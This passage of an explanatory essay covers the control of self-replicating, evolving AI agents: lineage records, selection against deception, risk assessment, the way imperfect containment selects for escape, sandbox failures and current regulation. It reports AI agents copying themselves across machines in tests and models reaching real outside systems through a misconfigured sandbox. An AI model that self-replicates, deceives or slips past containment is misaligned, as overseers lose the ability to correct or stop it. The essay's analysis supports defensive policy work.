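Rana and Singh also propose that developers run shutdown tests, specified in advance, to check that a system still accepts correction in conditions unlike its training. Permission rules work only where the software enforces them. An agent that breaks into a computer doesn't ask the computer's owner for approval, so owners need their own defences. The Live in the Future blog post *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* recommends removing any permission an agent doesn't need and requiring human approval for commands that start processes, transfer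 files or open network connections.

### Records of descent

Müller and colleagues want people to treat adapters, merges and other model variants as genetic material. Rana and Singh would turn this into a duty for developers of "high-impact agentic systems" to keep records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, deployment settings and reward models (models that score another model's output during training). If testers found a hidden fault in one adapter, the developer could look up which systems had inherited it instead of testing them all.

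Signing would let computers enforce the records. A developer calculates a short fingerprint of a variant's files and signs it with a secret key. Before running the variant, a computer recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one character in the files changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. To revoke a variant, the developer adds it to a list that computers check before running anything.

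If every new instance had to start from the same signed files, a population could grow but not evolve, because changes an agent made to its prompt or notes would not carry over to new instances. This would also prevent agents from passing on useful lessons. Developers could keep some of the benefit through a kind of breeding, in which they periodically review the notes and sign the ones they want later agents to inherit.

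Records show where a trait came from but not necessarily why it arose. Sheth and colleagues point out that small changes in an open-ended system can have cascading effects, and that researchers often can't recreate the feedback the system received. A developer can still withdraw a faulty lineage without knowing what caused the fault, but may not be able to prevent it from recurring.

### Making deception unprofitable

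The third group of proposals would leave copying and variation in place but change which variants benefit. In their abstract in The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose to "reshape selection pressures" to put deception and loss of control at a disadvantage.

Tests don't have to catch every deceptive variant to achieve this. Suppose deception brings a variant 10% more copies than its honest rivals, and in each round tests catch a share *c* of its copies, which people then delete. The variant loses ground if

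1.1 × (1 − *c*) < 1

so catching just over 9% of its copies is enough. If deception brought 50% more copies, the tests would have to catch more than a third. False alarms raise the requirement. If the tests also wrongly remove 5% of honest copies, they have to catch about 14% of the deceptive ones in the first example.

A penalty for deception has to reduce copying of the deceptive system. Reporting that a chatbot is deceptive doesn't do this if the company keeps selling it and builds the next version from it. Rana and Singh argue that deception matters more when deceptive variants can persist, recombine and succeed across deployments. Deleting a deceptive agent therefore achieves little if its notes or adapters remain in use elsewhere.

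### An assessment of evolvability

Developers and regulators also have to decide which systems need such controls. Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing risk management, which mostly examines what a model can do and how people intend to use it. The assessment would look at five properties of the whole system around a model: reproduction, inheritance, variation, selection and access to an environment.

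A company's coding agent could have all five features without anyone planning it. The agent starts helpers, each of which reads and revises its notes. The company keeps the notes of whichever team finishes the most work, and the agents can rent cloud servers. None of these features is unusual on its own, and an assessment of the language model would miss most of them. The company could stop this process by withdrawing the agents' access to the cloud account or by clearing the notes after each project.

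Access to an environment is a useful criterion because it separates such an agent from the harmless bus-timetable program, which can't reach anything outside itself. The proposal's weakness is that Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but mostly list prohibitions and precautions, without specifying how much inherited variation would be too much. One possible measure is the average number of successors an instance starts without human approval, together with how closely those successors resemble it.

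### How partial control selects for resistance

Controls can create selection pressure. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue, in a passage quoted by Boudry, that imperfect containment of something that evolves is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it favours whatever gets around it.

Suppose each clean-up of infected computers removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of a rare variant that hides better. One in a hundred ordinary copies survives, compared with one in ten copies of the variant, so each round multiplies the ratio of variant to ordinary copies by ten. If the variant starts as 1 copy in 10,000, it makes up half the survivors after four rounds.

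How much this matters depends on how fast the copies multiply between clean-ups. If both types multiply 20-fold, each round leaves a fifth as many ordinary copies as before but twice as many of the variant:

| Clean-ups | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 199,980 | 200 | 200,180 |
| 2 | 39,996 | 400 | 40,396 |
| 3 | 7,999 | 800 | 8,799 |
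| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 320 | 3,200 | 3,520 |
| 6 | 64 | 6,400 | 6,464 |

The population falls by 99.7% in four rounds, so the control seems to be working just before it fails. From then on, most copies are ones that the clean-up can't keep down.

If the copies multiplied only fivefold between clean-ups, the resistant ones would halve in number each round and die out too. The announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any control short of perfect will select most strongly for escape. Imperfect control does select for escape, but it can still succeed, provided it removes even the most resistant variant faster than that variant multiplies.

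Starting controls while the population is small also helps. A variant that occurs once in 10,000 copies is almost certain to be present in a population of a million, but has only about a 10% chance of being present in a population of a thousand.

Antibiotics select for resistance in the same way. They kill susceptible bacteria, and any resistant ones can multiply with less competition. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium that resists one drug will rarely resist them all. If 1 in 10,000 copies of an AI agent could evade each of two independent controls, only 1 in 100 million could evade both. But the controls might not be independent, because one stolen administrator password could get an agent past both.

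Tests can also select for resistance. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes Avida programs that evolved to stop copying themselves during a test that eliminated fast copiers. Sheth and colleagues therefore call for oversight and safety evaluations that adapt as the system changes. Keeping some tests out of the selection process would also show whether variants had merely adapted to the tests used in it.

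### Steady leakage

A control can also fail without any resistance, if new copies keep escaping. Suppose a company's agents sometimes start copies outside the permitted environment, and each stray copy leaves an average of 0.8 successors before someone removes it. Every line of strays will eventually die out. But if ten new strays appear in each generation, the number in the next generation is

*N*′ = 0.8*N* + 10

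which settles at 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. An inspector who followed any single line would conclude that the control worked, yet there would always be about 50 strays. The level depends on both the leak and the clean-up:

| New strays per generation | Successors per stray | Number of strays in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 200 |
| 10 | 1 or more | Grows without limit |

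If the company uses more agents every year, the leak will probably grow too. If the inflow rises by 5% per generation, the number of strays eventually grows at the same rate, doubling about every 14 generations. More generally, *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows that the total number of strays over all generations stays finite only if the total number of new arrivals does.

Leakage also gives resistance more chances to arise. If one stray copy in 10,000 has a change that lets it leave more than one successor on average, a steady population of 50 strays will produce such a copy about every 200 generations. Many of these will die out by chance, but once one becomes established, its lineage can persist without further leaks.

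### Precautions in experiments

Researchers who study replicators usually try to make escape impossible, not just unlikely. Hintze's sandbox, for example, blocked network access and stopped his replicators from starting other processes. Ray's simulated computer is a less suitable approach for language models because they can write code that runs on ordinary machines.

Some abilities are hard to test without access to anything outside the sandbox, so for RepliBench, Black and colleagues used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where they could. They never asked a model to carry out the whole replication process, so a model that passes every task might still fail to put the steps together. A model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate autonomously.

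Palisade Research ran a more realistic test. According to Live in the Future, an openly available model copied itself to virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, one after another. The researchers had given the machines security flaws, and the agents could run commands without human approval. Such a test gives better evidence of what a model can do, but its safety depends more on how well the researchers control the machines.

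A sandbox also has to be set up correctly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. If an experiment needs no outside connection, researchers can avoid this mistake by using computers without network hardware.

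### What current rules cover

Existing rules cover self-replication to some extent but very little of heritable change. *Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the European Commission, lists models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" among possible risks. Recitals explain a law's purpose but don't impose duties by themselves.

A voluntary code that accompanies the Act is more specific. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to consider whether a model can replicate or modify itself, and to report within five days of learning that a model has copied its weights out of secure storage. The code covers both original and fine-tuned versions of a model, but it doesn't require developers to track which versions leave the most descendants.

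The United States has no comparable federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July that has not become law, would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model and unauthorized copying of its weights, but none of the bill's definitions mentions self-replication.

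The bill applies only to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would exclude the models best suited to spreading on small devices. Training a model with 26 billion parameters, the size that Zhou and Freeman ran on television boxes, on 36 trillion tokens would take about

6 × (26 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (36 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 5.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>

operations, or about one eighteenth of the threshold. A high threshold makes sense for finding the most capable models, but a replicator also benefits from being small.

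States have passed some laws of their own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that resemble industry practice became law. In August 2026, Whitford's *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* raised the unresolved question of how lawmakers should deal with serious incidents in testing that don't pose an imminent catastrophic risk. An escaped replicator might look like such an incident at first, when it has harmed nobody and is still easy to remove.

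The proposal that comes closest to covering inheritance is about liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, has drafted a template bill for developers who publish an AI model's weights. They would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any model derived from the original, even if they had not been negligent. This liability would last five years, but a lineage could last longer. Courts would need to establish which models descend from which, so lineage records would become valuable evidence.

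Companies' own rules may have become weaker. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies it studied in 2024 set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous replication. A model that approached a threshold would need stronger protection for its weights and safeguards on its use. The blog Live in the Future reports that Anthropic removed self-replication from these thresholds in February 2026, and that OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that would not prevent a release. The blog is a weak source, and it acknowledges that the companies' internal practices may be stricter than their published policies.

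### Open weights and the cost to research

No one can centrally control all copying of models whose weights are already public. Anyone can copy them legally, so a rule against unauthorized copying doesn't apply, and users can switch off signature checks on their own computers. Developers therefore have the most control before they publish the weights. Staged releases, which The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose, would help. A developer could first offer a model only through its own servers, where it can still withdraw it, and publish the weights later if no serious problem appears.

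Once a model is published, the remaining controls are on the computers that run it. Cloud providers can check who rents their machines and shut down accounts that agents have opened for themselves. Hintze adds that today's large models need so much computing power that their covert spread would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. Small models on household devices that nobody monitors would be harder to detect.

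Reviewing every variant would be expensive. If a website received 1,000 new adapters a day and each review took two hours, it would need 250 reviewers working eight-hour days. They would spend most of their time on harmless adapters for tasks such as translation or drawing. Automatic tests would cost less, but they would favour variants that happen to pass them. Limiting the duty to high-impact agents, as Rana and Singh do, avoids most of this cost, but a harmless-looking adapter could still end up in such an agent.

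Oversight can also require more resources as a project continues. Sheth and colleagues expect open-ended systems to produce more complex output the longer they run, which would take more computing and human effort to evaluate. A small university group might have the resources to run such an experiment but not to supervise it.

A ban on unsupervised self-copying would hinder research much less than restrictions on inheritance would. AlphaEvolve and similar systems need to keep and combine successful variants, but separate software can do the copying. In the Z80 experiments, programs solved more of the hard tasks when the system copied them than when they copied themselves. The ban should still allow contained experiments, because researchers need replicators to measure how many copies a control removes and which variants survive it.
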